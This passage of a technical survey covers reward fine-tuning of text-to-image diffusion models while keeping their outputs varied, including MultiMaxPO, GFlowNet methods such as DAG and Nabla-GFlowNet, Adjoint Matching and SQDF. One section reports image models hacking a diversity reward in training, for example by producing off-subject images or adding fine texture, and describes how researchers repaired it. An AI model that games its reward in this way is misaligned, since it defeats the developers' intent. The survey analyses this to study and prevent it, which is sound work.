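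[Φ(x_{T−1}) − Φ(x_T)] + … + [Φ(x₀) − Φ(x₁)] = Φ(x₀) − Φ(x_T)

The starting potential does not depend on the policy. If the final potential is also the same for every outcome, usually zero, shaping adds the same total to every policy's return and cannot change their ranking. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, explains why tasks that end need this condition.

DRIFT does not meet this condition. Its potential is zero for the starting noise and equals the image's diversity d(x₀) at the end, so the added rewards sum to d(x₀), which is an ordinary diversity bonus. The error in the proof is that it subtracts λd from the value of every state, including the finished image. No reward follows the finished image, so its value should be zero, but the proof makes it −λd(x₀). Subtracting λd(x₀) from each image's final reward would repair the proof but cancel the bonus.

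Two simple policies show the order reversing. One always draws the same harbour, which has a reward of 0.60. The other draws that harbour half the time and an unrelated cliff, which has a reward of 0.50, the other half. In a large group, the average distance from an image to the others is 0 for the first policy and 0.5 for the second.

| Policy | Average reward | Average distance | Total at λ = 0.5 |
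|---|---|---|---|
| Always the harbour | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Harbour or cliff | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.80 |

The repetitive policy scores higher under the original reward, but the varied one scores higher under the total whenever λ is above 0.1. This example adds the bonus directly to the reward, which is the form the theorem covers. The theorem doesn't cover the separately standardised advantages that DRIFT uses in training. It also assumes that an image's diversity depends only on that image's state, when it also depends on the other images in the group.

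None of this undermines the experiments. The bonus in DRIFT has to change the optimum, because the original optimum is the collapse that DRIFT is meant to avoid.

### Rewarding the best image for each kind

A distance rewards any difference. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, let the developer list the kinds of image that a set should contain, which they call target modes. A scoring rule or classifier then gives each image a score r_d for each mode d. The score for a set of k images is

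Σ_d max_i r_d(xᵢ, c)

so each mode counts only through the best image for it. An image earns credit for a mode if removing it would lower that maximum. Take three lighthouse pictures and three modes:

| Image | Day | Dusk | Night | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The set scores 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.7. The first image earns only 0.1 because the second is almost as good a day scene. The second earns nothing because it isn't the best at any of the three. The third earns 0.6 because it beats the others by 0.1 on dusk and 0.5 on night. If the three scores were instead added up within each image, every image would total 1 and the reward would not push the model to change.

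If each image belongs to exactly one mode, and the generator produces mode d with probability q_d, the expected score is

Σ_d [ 1 − (1 − q_d)ᵏ ]

If a generator makes 90% day scenes and 10% night scenes, a set of two includes a day scene with probability 0.99 and a night scene with probability 0.19, so the average score is 0.99 + 0.19 = 1.18. With an even split, both probabilities are 0.75 and the average score is 1.5. Onoda and colleagues prove that equal shares are the unique optimum for any set size k above 1. At k = 1 the score is always 1, so it does not reward coverage.

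The MultiMaxPO training method generates more than k images and averages each image's credit over many possible sets of k. It standardises the credit for each mode within the group, adds these credits across modes, and uses the sum as the advantage in GRPO with a KL penalty.

In a toy problem with nine modes, the rarest mode's share rose from 1% to 11%, an equal share. Onoda and colleagues then tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to cover seven colour modes, such as red, cool and dark grey. A fixed rule computed the colour scores from the pixels. The average best score per colour in sets of 12 images rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.370 after tuning. GRPO with the same colour scores but k = 1 reached only 0.227.

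Their main experiment concerned the perceived race and gender of people in pictures of occupations. They trained on 1,080 prompts about people and tested on 200 occupations, with 16 images for each. The Fairness Score in the table is 1 if all the images together are split equally among five perceived-race categories, and 0 if they all fall into one. The CLIP classifier also supplied the training reward, while the other two were held out of training.

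| Method | CLIP | Qwen2.5-VL | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| GRPO with category counts | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| MultiMaxPO | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

PickScore and prompt matching stayed at or slightly above the base model's level. The count-based method assigns each image only to its most likely category, so it discards partial evidence for rare categories. If no image in the group is assigned to a category, the method can't reward any image for it, whereas MultiMaxPO can still credit the image that comes closest.

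The improvement for individual prompts was smaller. All five categories appeared in 19% of the 16-image sets, up from 9% for the base model, but a perfectly even generator would reach 86%. A pooled score can hide such gaps, since a model could score 1 by drawing each occupation with a different group of people. The Fairness Score also rose less on FLUX.1-dev, from 0.39 to 0.58 with FairFace, but each training step there used an eighth as many images.

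MultiMaxPO suits variety that a developer can name and measure. It does not protect the many differences in pose, layout and background that nobody has listed, and it cannot reward a mode that the generator never produces.

### How a model can hack a diversity reward

A diversity reward is itself an imperfect measure, so a model can raise it without producing the variety people want. Average squared distance, for instance, is highest when images are at the extremes. Suppose the only feature is brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Images spread evenly across this range have an average squared distance of 1/6. If half are black and half are white, the average is 1/2, which is three times as high even though there are only two kinds of picture. DreamSim has many more dimensions, but its squared distance also rewards images most when they are far from the centre of the group.

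Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) document two real cases in *DivRL*. They tuned FLUX.1 Kontext, which uses a photograph of a subject and a prompt to generate an image of the same subject in a new setting. Its images tend to copy the photograph's pose and viewpoint. To discourage this, they divided each image into a 48 by 48 grid and computed how similar each cell's features were to every other cell's. The reward was 1 minus the correlation between the photograph's table of similarities and the generated image's.

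During training, the model began producing images that no longer showed the right subject, since random content also differs from the photograph. Wang and colleagues added a second score, v, for how well the subject's details match, and subtracted 5(0.5 − v)² whenever v fell below 0.5. The penalty is 0.05 at v = 0.4 and 0.8 at v = 0.1, so the model can vary the image freely as long as the subject stays recognisable. Weighted sums of the two scores usually improved one at the expense of the other.

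The model also learned to add fine texture, which changed the similarities between cells without changing the pose. Averaging the features over two-by-two blocks of cells largely removed these artefacts.

Even after both repairs, the gain depended on how they measured it. The trained diversity score rose from 0.659 to 0.689. The same calculation with features from DINO, which was not used in training, rose from 0.433 to 0.453. The overlap between the subject's outline and its outline in the photograph stayed at 0.694. Rewarding difference from a fixed photograph also allows collapse, because a model could draw every image in the same new pose and still receive the reward.

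MultiMaxPO has a milder version of the problem. When Onoda and colleagues increased k beyond five, the CLIP score used in training kept rising, but scores from the two held-out classifiers levelled off. They therefore kept k equal to the number of modes. In the colour experiment, they also multiplied each colour score by PickScore so that a poor image could not get a high reward just for being the reddest.

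### Keeping variety without a diversity reward

*iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) avoids these hacks by keeping the reward unchanged. It instead changes which denoising steps the model trains on and which sampling paths it learns from.

Training begins with updates at only five of the 20 denoising steps and adds five more every ten rounds. Neupane and colleagues argue that the updated steps should include early ones, unlike in methods that train only late steps. A small change at an early step changes the finished image more, so the model can reach a high reward with less distortion elsewhere. They also argue that each updated step narrows the range of possible images, so updating fewer steps preserves more of that range.

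Their proof of the second point assumes that steps without updates behave exactly as in the base model. Clark and colleagues' LoRA-switching test showed that this isn't true of a network that uses the same weights at every step. Neupane and colleagues' measurements still support the conclusion. They calculated how much a small region of starting noise shrinks as it becomes images, and it shrank less with sparse updates. The difference in log volume was 1,605 (standard error 437). Spread over the 16,384 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.4's compressed image, that is about 10% more width in each direction. The calculation covers only the neighbourhood of individual paths, so it doesn't measure how many separate compositions survive.

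When sampling, iADD follows four paths per prompt, drops those with low expected reward and splits the promising ones. Neupane and colleagues credit the splitting with better diversity, but it also risks producing similar images, since branches that split late share a composition. Making the selection stricter lowered the Inception Score from 1.304 to 1.283.

The experiments compared versions of the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using a CLIP score for prompt matching as the reward. At similar reward, DDPO had a higher Inception Score when it updated any five steps than when it updated all 20. In a version that also split paths, choosing steps from the whole process worked better than choosing only late ones. At a matched Inception Score of about 1.28, the versions with path selection had higher CLIP scores than DDPO on both common and difficult prompts.

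They also compared iADD with two group-relative methods on prompts about animals' activities, calculating LPIPS diversity from 24 images per prompt. One of these methods, BranchGRPO, splits its sampling paths, as iADD does.

| Method | CLIP score | Inception Score | LPIPS diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO | 0.389 | 1.275 | 0.762 |
| BranchGRPO | 0.385 | 1.292 | 0.745 |
| iADD | 0.383 | 1.304 | 0.769 |
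| iADD with GRPO advantages | 0.413 | 1.294 | 0.778 |

iADD, DanceGRPO and BranchGRPO have nearly the same reward, and iADD's LPIPS diversity is 1% higher than DanceGRPO's and 3% higher than BranchGRPO's. Combining iADD with GRPO is more impressive, because it gives both the highest reward and the highest LPIPS diversity, though it improves on DanceGRPO by 6% in CLIP score and only 2% in diversity. Liu and colleagues report much larger diversity gains at equal reward for DRIFT, but they used different rewards, prompts and measures, and DRIFT trained directly on one of those measures.

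## GFlowNet training that samples in proportion to reward

A generative flow network (GFlowNet) is trained to produce each object with probability proportional to its reward. This differs from adding variety to the reward, which changes what the generator maximises but still trains it to maximise. If one picture has a reward of 2 and another has a reward of 1, a perfect GFlowNet makes the first twice as often as the second, whereas a perfect maximiser makes only the first.

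### Flow and detailed balance

A GFlowNet builds an object in steps, and several routes may lead to the same object. The theory treats reward as a fluid that flows from a single source through a network of pipes, and each outlet must receive an amount equal to its reward. Suppose the outlets are two pictures, A with reward 2 and B with reward 1. The GFlowNet first draws one of two sketches, U or V. Sketch U always becomes A, while V can become either picture.

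The flow F(s) is the total amount that passes through state s. Three units must leave the start, two for A and one for B. The backward policy determines how much of a state's flow came from each of its predecessors. If it assigns half of A's flow to each sketch, U carries one unit and V carries two, one for each picture. The forward policy follows these proportions. From the start, it moves to U with probability 1/3 and to V with probability 2/3, and from V it moves to A or B with equal probability. It therefore reaches A with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, as required.

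Detailed balance is the condition that both policies agree about the flow through every pipe:

F(s) · P_forward(s′ | s) = F(s′) · P_backward(s | s′)

For the pipe from V to A, both sides equal 2 × 1/2 = 1. If the condition holds for every step and the flow into each finished object equals its reward, the forward policy samples objects in proportion to their reward.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving GFlowNets for Text-to-Image Diffusion Alignment*, apply this theory to image generators. The terms correspond as follows.

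| GFlowNet | Diffusion model |
|---|---|
| State | A noisy picture xₜ, with its step number and prompt |
| Forward policy | One denoising step by the generator |
| Backward policy | One noising step, which stays fixed during training |
| Flow | The total reward of all images, each weighted by how likely noising is to turn it into xₜ |
| Finished object | The image x₀, whose flow equals its reward R(x₀) |

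With n for the probability of a noising step, detailed balance becomes

F(xₜ) p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) = F(xₜ₋₁) n(xₜ | xₜ₋₁)

Multiplying these equations along a whole path cancels the intermediate flows. Noising turns every image into practically the same pure noise, so the flow at x_T is just the total reward Z times the probability of that noise. What remains is

probability of the path = ( R(x₀) / Z ) · Πₜ n(xₜ | xₜ₋₁)

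The noising probabilities of all the paths from one image sum to one, so adding up the paths gives p(x₀) = R(x₀)/Z.

The backward policy corrects for the number of routes to each outcome. Some reinforcement learning methods add a bonus for randomness, which makes the probability of each route proportional to the reward at its end. In the example, two routes lead to A and one to B, with weights of 2, 2 and 1, so A would get 80% of the samples instead of two-thirds. In a diffusion model, infinitely many routes lead to each image, and as Zhang and colleagues point out, the total weight isn't finite.

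### DAG

Zhang and colleagues call their method diffusion alignment with GFlowNets (DAG). Its main version, DAG-DB, takes the logarithm of the balance equation and minimises the squared mismatch:

( log F(xₜ) + log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) − log F(xₜ₋₁) − log n(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) )²

A second, smaller network estimates the flow. DAG sets F(xₜ) = F̃(xₜ) · R(x̂₀), where x̂₀ is the finished image that the generator predicts from xₜ. The reward R(x̂₀) gives a starting estimate, and the network learns only the factor F̃. Training on the LAION aesthetic predictor made little progress without the R(x̂₀) factor, or when the reward model scored the noisy image directly.

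The other version, DAG-KL, measures the mismatch at each step as a KL divergence. Its gradient is the average of

b · ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ)

where b is the expression inside the squared loss. This is DDPO's update with −b in place of the reward. If the generator takes a step more often than the flow justifies, b is positive and training makes the step less probable. On samples from the current model, the squared loss gives the same gradient apart from a constant factor.

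"In proportion to reward" needs some care, because R is not the reward model's score r. ImageReward's scores can be negative, and HPSv2's lie so close together that proportional sampling would hardly improve the images. Three images with scores of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.10 would get shares of about 43%, 42% and 14%. Zhang and colleagues therefore use R = exp(r/β) with β = 0.01, which changes the shares to 73%, 27% and almost nothing. (Their paper writes β for the inverse, 100.)

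The DAG paper compares DAG with DDPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, tuned with LoRA. It measures diversity by computing the FID between two batches of 2,048 images from the same model, counting a higher value as better. Two such batches differ only by sampling error, which grows with the spread of the images, so the measure does respond to variety, but it doesn't separate variety within a prompt from differences between prompts.

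| Method | Aesthetic score | Diversity | ImageReward | Diversity | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | 6.33 | 13.59 | 0.29 | 26.04 | 0.29 | 19.49 |
| DAG-DB | 6.63 | 14.09 | 0.51 | 44.91 | 0.30 | 17.95 |
| DAG-KL | 6.50 | 13.63 | 0.48 | 30.37 | 0.30 | 21.85 |

DAG-DB is much more diverse on ImageReward, but all three methods are about equally diverse on the aesthetic predictor, and DAG-DB is less diverse than DDPO on HPSv2. The comparison uses DDPO's last checkpoint and the earliest saved DAG checkpoint with a higher reward. This is a sensible way to match rewards, but it gives little information about how much diversity DAG keeps with further training. By the end of training, both DAG versions had reached an aesthetic score of 7.66, while DDPO had reached 6.32.

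The baseline may also have been weak. Zhang and colleagues sampled about 51,000 images per run, and Clark and colleagues report that DDPO reached 7.4 on the same predictor with 50,000.

Zhang and colleagues showed the intended behaviour more clearly in a toy experiment, where they trained a small generator using a classifier's probability that the image showed a car, truck, ship or plane as the reward. With DDPO, the generator ended up drawing one kind of plane, but with DAG it drew several classes of vehicle. Under both methods, the classifier recognised almost every image as one of the four vehicles. Since nearly all successful images have the same reward, maximising reward doesn't favour keeping or dropping any of them, whereas sampling in proportion to reward requires drawing them equally often.

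DAG's target leaves out the base model, so a bizarre image that the reward model overrates should appear as often as a good one with the same score. For practical use, Zhang and colleagues recommend targeting the base model's probability times R. To do this, a developer replaces the noising term in the loss with the base model's denoising step.

### Using the reward's gradient

Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets*, adopt this target and make each training step more informative. Their method is called Nabla-GFlowNet, after the symbol ∇ for a gradient. DAG checks a single number per denoising step. Nabla-GFlowNet differentiates the logarithm of the balance equation with respect to the cleaner picture xₜ₋₁, which removes F(xₜ):

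∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) = ∇ log n(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) + ∇ log F(xₜ₋₁)

Both sides now have one entry for every number in the image, which makes 16,384 for Stable Diffusion's compressed images. The method can therefore learn which changes to an image would raise its reward, but like ReFL and DRaFT, it needs a differentiable reward model.

The same equation should hold for the base model, with its own denoising probability q and its own flow. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the noising term:

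∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) − ∇ log q(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) = ∇ log F̃(xₜ₋₁)

Here F̃ is the tuned model's flow divided by the base model's. This is the residual version, and its target is q(x)R(x). Each denoising step is Gaussian, so the left side equals (μₚ − μ_q)/sₜ², the difference between the two models' means divided by the step's variance. The tuned model's mean should therefore be the base model's mean plus sₜ² times the gradient of log F̃.

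That gradient comes partly from the reward model and partly from a small extra network g:

∇ log F̃(xₜ) = (γₜ/β) ∇r( x̂₀(xₜ) ) + g(xₜ)

The learned correction g is included because x̂₀ is a poor guide to the final image's reward early in sampling. If a noisy picture could become either a harbour or a storm, the predicted image is a blurred average of the two, and its reward may be close to neither outcome's. The factor γₜ = αₜ² reduces the reward's influence at the noisy steps for the same reason. The training loss also pushes g toward zero for the finished image. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found the correction effectively negligible in practice.

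Differentiating with respect to the noisier image xₜ gives a second condition. The proof that the residual version samples from q(x)R(x) requires both conditions, but training can give the second a weight of zero. The full loss also penalises changes in the noise prediction since the previous update, which makes training slower but more stable.

### Results on Stable Diffusion

Liu, Xiao and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with rank-8 LoRA for up to 200 updates, using three random seeds per method. They updated the model on only a tenth of the denoising steps in each path, apparently without much harm. They measured diversity as the variance of DreamSim features across a set of images, and used FID to compare the tuned model's images with the base model's for each prompt. The sets are small, so even the base model has an FID of 216 or 563 against itself.

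| Method | Aesthetic score | Diversity | FID | HPSv2 | Diversity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.83 | 0.359 | 216 | 0.238 | 0.378 | 563 |
| DDPO | 6.68 | 0.330 | 312 | 0.252 | – | 681 |
| ReFL | 9.53 | 0.082 | 1,765 | 0.367 | 0.198 | 1,191 |
| DRaFT, last step | 10.16 | 0.042 | 1,665 | 0.370 | 0.190 | 1,222 |
| DRaFT-LV | 10.21 | 0.064 | 1,854 | 0.375 | 0.211 | 1,164 |
| DAG-DB | 7.73 | 0.159 | 595 | 0.252 | 0.325 | 866 |
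| DAG-DB with base model | 7.20 | 0.194 | 1,065 | 0.255 | 0.325 | 840 |
| Nabla-GFlowNet | 7.90 | 0.297 | 317 | 0.353 | 0.244 | 1,000 |

DRaFT-LV, a variant of DRaFT, adds noise to the finished image and denoises it again before scoring. The dash replaces a printed value of 0.035, almost certainly a misprint, since DDPO's reward and FID had barely moved.

On the aesthetic predictor, Nabla-GFlowNet kept 83% of the base model's diversity. DAG-DB reached a slightly lower reward and kept only 44%. A version of DAG with the base model added to its target kept 54%, but had a lower reward and large differences between seeds. That version's target has the same form as Nabla-GFlowNet's, so Nabla-GFlowNet's use of reward gradients probably explains much of the gap between them.

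The comparison with ReFL and DRaFT is harder to interpret because the table uses each method's highest-reward checkpoint. The DRaFT models had raised the aesthetic score about twice as much as Nabla-GFlowNet, and an earlier DRaFT checkpoint would have produced more varied images. To account for this, Liu, Xiao and colleagues plot checkpoints from every fifth update, and they report that Nabla-GFlowNet had the better trade-off curve between reward and diversity.

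The HPSv2 figures are less favourable. Nabla-GFlowNet achieved 84% of DRaFT-LV's gain in reward but also had 80% of its loss in diversity. Stopping DRaFT-LV a little earlier might have produced nearly the same model.

With ImageReward, ReFL and DRaFT scored only 0.14 to 0.16, compared with 0.22 for Nabla-GFlowNet and 0.53 for Nabla-GFlowNet without the second balance condition. The comparison was probably unfair to the gradient baselines, because their loss replaced negative scores with zero. Images with negative scores therefore contributed no gradient, and the base model's average score was slightly below zero. DAG-DB scored 0.47, but its diversity was 0.268, compared with 0.399 for Nabla-GFlowNet and 0.359 without the second condition.

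Several variations on the aesthetic run show what affects diversity. Removing the factor γₜ made reward rise faster but reduced variety and moved the images further from the base model's. Raising the reward weight from 5,000 to 10,000 had the same effects. Weakening the base model's influence by raising its probabilities to a power η below 1 improved the trade-off. This also evens out those probabilities, so at η = 0.5, base odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1.

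Those reward weights cast doubt on the usual explanation for the method's variety, which is that it samples in proportion to R. A weight of 10,000 corresponds to β = 0.0001. Taken at face value, this means a gap of 0.01 on the ten-point aesthetic scale multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring image by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, so the target for each prompt is practically a single image. A model that still had 83% of the base model's diversity was far from that target. Its variety must have come from the path that training took and from stopping after 200 restrained updates.

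### The same target as a KL penalty

When R(x) = exp(r(x, c)/β), the residual target q(x)R(x) is the reward-weighted distribution, which is also the optimum of reward tuning with a KL penalty of strength β. A GFlowNet and a KL-penalised model trained perfectly at the same β would therefore have the same variety and average reward, and the same odds formula applies to both.

Liu, Xiao and colleagues restate a theorem connecting GFlowNets with entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, which gives a bonus for randomness. If we fix the backward policy and add β times its logarithm to the reward at every step, the two have the same optimal policy. In the example with pictures A and B, this extra reward removes the advantage of having two routes.

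Any advantage of GFlowNets must therefore come from how they approach the optimum. One possible advantage is that detailed balance has to hold for every denoising step, whichever model produced it, so a developer could train on stored images that the current model no longer makes. Suppose the target requires night scenes half the time, but the model now draws one in a million. Along the path to a stored night scene, the logs of the two sides of the balance equation would differ by about 13 in total, and reducing the loss would raise the probability of night scenes. The usual KL-penalised gradient provides no such correction until the model happens to draw a night scene.

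DAG and Nabla-GFlowNet make little use of this freedom, since both train on images from the current model or a very recent copy.

In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues compared Nabla-GFlowNet with GRPO plus a KL penalty. They rescaled the rewards to run from 0 to 1.

| Generator and reward | Diversity, GRPO with KL | Diversity, Nabla-GFlowNet | Reward, GRPO with KL | Reward, Nabla-GFlowNet |
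|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | 0.415 | 0.419 | 0.550 | 0.557 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2 | 0.434 | 0.457 | 0.596 | 0.597 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.401 | 0.397 | 0.741 | 0.711 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv2 | 0.403 | 0.401 | 0.791 | 0.730 |

The two methods have nearly the same DreamSim diversity in three of the four settings, and both lost 38% to 44% of the base model's diversity. Nabla-GFlowNet did somewhat better with HPSv2 on the older generator but reached lower rewards on the newer one. These results fit the theory well, although two methods with the same target should agree this closely only if they used similar reward strengths and trained for long enough.

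Keeping more variety at a given β requires a different target. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, add a term to each image's reward that depends on the model's whole output distribution. This term either penalises drift from the base model or rewards diversity as measured by DreamSim. Their models matched the peak reward of KL-tuned models with up to 29% more diversity.

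### Where proportional sampling fails

A GFlowNet needs a well-chosen β as much as a KL penalty does. Conservation of flow guarantees only that flow matches R, although *Discovering Latent Graphs with GFlowNets for Diverse Conditional Image Generation* (2025) credits it with preventing the network from favouring dominant outcomes. If exponentiating the scores makes one image's R 10⁴³ times another's, the balanced network sends practically all the flow to the first.

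A sharply peaked R also makes training harder. Zhang and colleagues increased the weight on the reward gradually over the first half of each run, which made training more stable and hardly changed the final result. Liu, Xiao and colleagues averaged the reward gradient over three slightly perturbed copies of each predicted image, because the reward can change abruptly between nearly identical images.

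Flow estimates are never exact, and their errors can add up. Suppose the logarithms of the two sides of the balance equation differ by 0.1 at each of 50 steps. The squared loss is only 0.01 per step. Errors of random sign mostly cancel, but if they all have the same sign, they sum to 5, and the path is about 150 times too likely or too unlikely.

Another limit of the gradient version is that training can match the two sides of its residual equation only on average. For a given xₜ, the left side is the same for every xₜ₋₁, since both denoising steps are Gaussians with the same variance, but the right side generally varies with xₜ₋₁. The residual derivation also assumes that the base model satisfies detailed balance with its own noising process. Liu, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the result is biased when it does not, and derive another learned term to correct this.

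A GFlowNet can collapse during training even when its target distribution is reasonable. In *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tuned a small language model, GPT-2, to rewrite users' prompts and left the image generator unchanged. The reward combined the images' aesthetic quality with their relevance to the original prompt. The target was again a reward-weighted distribution, here based on the original language model, but ordinary GFlowNet training produced increasingly similar prompts.

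Over the same period, a growing share of the flow network's units became dormant, or barely active compared with the rest of their layer. Yun and colleagues suspect this left the network less able to learn from varied examples. They also attribute the problem to the reward arriving only after the last word, which makes it hard to tell which words contributed to it.

Their remedy periodically resets the last layer of the flow network during training, draws about half of the training examples from stored prompts, favouring those with high rewards, and uses the original language model's word probabilities as a signal at every step. With these changes, the prompts stayed more varied. Training on stored examples uses the freedom that DAG and Nabla-GFlowNet leave mostly unused, but favouring high rewards may not help much with good prompts that the model has rarely tried.

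## Other ways to train towards a reward-weighted distribution

KL-penalised training and GFlowNets that include the base model in their target are both meant to produce the reward-weighted distribution, but both can fail to reach it. With a KL penalty, even the exact optimum can differ from that distribution, because training changes the denoising steps but not the starting noise. One newer method removes this error. Others are designed to determine how each denoising step affects the final reward with less compute or more reliably.

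### The bias from the starting noise

However the model learns to denoise, the sampler still draws the starting noise x_T from the same Gaussian. For each x_T, the best the tuned model can do is to reweight the images that the base model makes from that noise:

p*(x₀ | x_T) = q(x₀ | x_T) exp( r(x₀)/β ) / Z(x_T)

*Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) traces the error to the constant Z(x_T), the average of exp(r/β) over the images that can follow from x_T. Z(x_T) is larger for starting noises that tend to give high-reward images. The reward-weighted distribution would use those noises more often, but the sampler can't, and dividing by Z(x_T) removes the extra weight they should get.

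Suppose the base model has two equally likely starting noises for "a lighthouse". One leads to a day scene 90% of the time and a night scene 10%, and the other does the reverse. Night scenes have a higher reward, and the gap makes exp(gap/β) equal to 9. The reward-weighted distribution then has 90% night scenes. KL-penalised training produces night scenes 50% of the time from the first noise and 99% from the second, an average of 74%. With a deterministic sampler, the share of night scenes would stay at 50%, because each starting noise leads to a single image and any change would incur an infinite penalty.

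Here the bias leaves the samples more varied than the target distribution. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) finds the same for a Gaussian distribution. When the sampler's output still depends on the starting noise, the Gaussian's mean moves too little towards the reward and its spread stays too wide.

The bias can also change the proportions of equally good images, which the KL optimum is supposed to preserve. Suppose there are two equally likely starting noises, one that gives a harbour or a smear equally often and one that always gives a cliff. The base model then makes twice as many cliffs as harbours, and removing the smears should keep that ratio. KL-penalised training instead turns the smears into harbours, so the ratio becomes one to one.

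Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' cure is a memoryless noise schedule. A flow-matching sampler can add fresh noise at each step and adjust the velocity to compensate, without changing the base model's distribution of noisy pictures at any time. With t running from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the image, they add noise with variance

σ(t)² = 2t / (1 − t)

per unit of time. This is infinite at the start, where it erases x_T, and falls to zero at the image. Every starting noise then leads to the same range of images, so Z(x_T) is constant and the optimum is the reward-weighted distribution. In the lighthouse example, each noise would give both scenes equally often before tuning and 90% night scenes afterwards.

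For diffusion models, the memoryless schedule is the many-step limit of DDPM, an early sampler that adds noise at every step. Other schedules can also make the output independent of the starting noise, but Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that only this one lets a developer switch to any sampler after training, including a deterministic one, and still get the reward-weighted distribution.

### Adjoint Matching

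The schedule makes the target correct, and the Adjoint Matching algorithm trains the model towards it. Each round has three steps:

1. Generate images with the memoryless sampler.
2. Compute the gradient of r/β at each finished image and carry it back along the path through the frozen base model. This gives a vector gₜ for every noisy picture.
3. Train the tuned velocity, pointing towards the image, to equal v_base + ½σ(t)²gₜ.

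DRaFT backpropagates the reward's gradient to the weights, while Adjoint Matching uses it only to set a regression target, which makes training more stable. An exact calculation of gₜ would include terms from differentiating through the changes that tuning has made so far. Adjoint Matching omits these terms because they average to zero at the optimum. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) notes that gₜ is therefore not generally the true gradient, though omitting the terms preserves the optimum.

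Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tuned their own flow-matching generator on ImageReward, with HPSv2 and PickScore held out. They gave the methods roughly equal training time and ran each three times. These are the results with a deterministic sampler:

| Method | HPSv2 | PickScore | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.9 | 18.2 | 56.5 |
| ReFL | 23.1 | 19.1 | 32.7 |
| DRaFT, last step | 24.4 | 19.4 | 27.4 |
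| DRaFT, 40 steps | 24.1 | 19.5 | 36.5 |
| Adjoint Matching, β = 0.001 | 23.3 | 19.6 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, β = 0.00008 | 24.5 | 19.8 | 37.2 |

At nearly the same HPSv2 score, Adjoint Matching lost 34% of the base model's diversity and last-step DRaFT lost 52%. Adjoint Matching also had the better trade-off curve between score and diversity in tests that varied β for Adjoint Matching and the number of updates for DRaFT.

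However, these models are far from the distribution in the theorem. At β = 0.001 the target for each prompt is practically one image, but the tuned model still had 76% of the base model's diversity. As with Nabla-GFlowNet, much of that diversity must come from the limited length of training.

The table also doesn't isolate the effect of the noise schedule, because every tuned model in it used the memoryless schedule during training. The direct evidence for the schedule is a one-dimensional test in which constant noise gave a biased distribution and the memoryless schedule matched the target.

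*A unified perspective on fine-tuning and sampling with diffusion and flow models* (2026) shows that if the training paths came from the optimal model, the Adjoint Matching loss would be a forward KL plus a term that doesn't affect the average gradient. In practice the paths come from the current model, so Adjoint Matching gets little of forward KL's protection for compositions the model has stopped making.

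### Learning from single denoising steps

Adjoint Matching needs a complete path for every update. Soft Q-based diffusion fine-tuning (SQDF), which *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* introduces, updates the model from one denoising step at a time. To do so it needs the soft Q-function, which measures how promising a noisy picture is:

Q(xₜ₋₁) = β log E[ exp( r(x₀)/β ) | xₜ₋₁ ]

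The average runs over the images that the base model could make from xₜ₋₁. Suppose there are two such images, equally likely, with rewards of 0 and 1. At β = 0.1 the soft Q-value is 0.93, well above the average reward of 0.5, because a model tuned at that strength would nearly always produce the better image.

Computing this average would mean finishing many images from every noisy picture. SQDF replaces it with the reward of one predicted image. Because the usual prediction x̂₀ is blurred at the early steps, SQDF uses a consistency model, a network that jumps from a noisy picture to a finished image in one step. With f for this network, the training loss is

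−γᵗ⁻¹ r( f(xₜ₋₁) ) + β KL( p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) ‖ q(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) )

The program computes xₜ₋₁ as the model's predicted mean plus random noise, so the reward's gradient can pass back through this step into the weights without having to pass through the rest of the path.

The discount γ, which is below 1, reduces the influence of the early steps, where the prediction is least reliable. At γ = 0.9, for example, the first of 50 steps would count 0.6% as much as the last. Training without the discount eventually reached a higher aesthetic score, but diversity and prompt matching fell sharply.

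Dandapanthula and Boffi's analysis gives another reason for a discount. They study reward guidance during generation, where methods often replace the same kind of average with one sampled image. They calculate that, for a Gaussian distribution and a quadratic reward, the correct distribution keeps 33% of the original variance at one reward strength, while the one-sample version keeps 14%. At twice that strength, the figures are 20% and 2%. The one-sample version also cannot steer towards a distant cluster with a higher reward. Using more samples helps very slowly. When the Gaussian has equal variance in every direction, weakening the reward at the noisy steps corrects the lost spread exactly. Guidance through a single deterministic prediction, which is closer to what SQDF uses, behaved similarly. A consistency model can therefore remove the blur without removing this source of lost variety.

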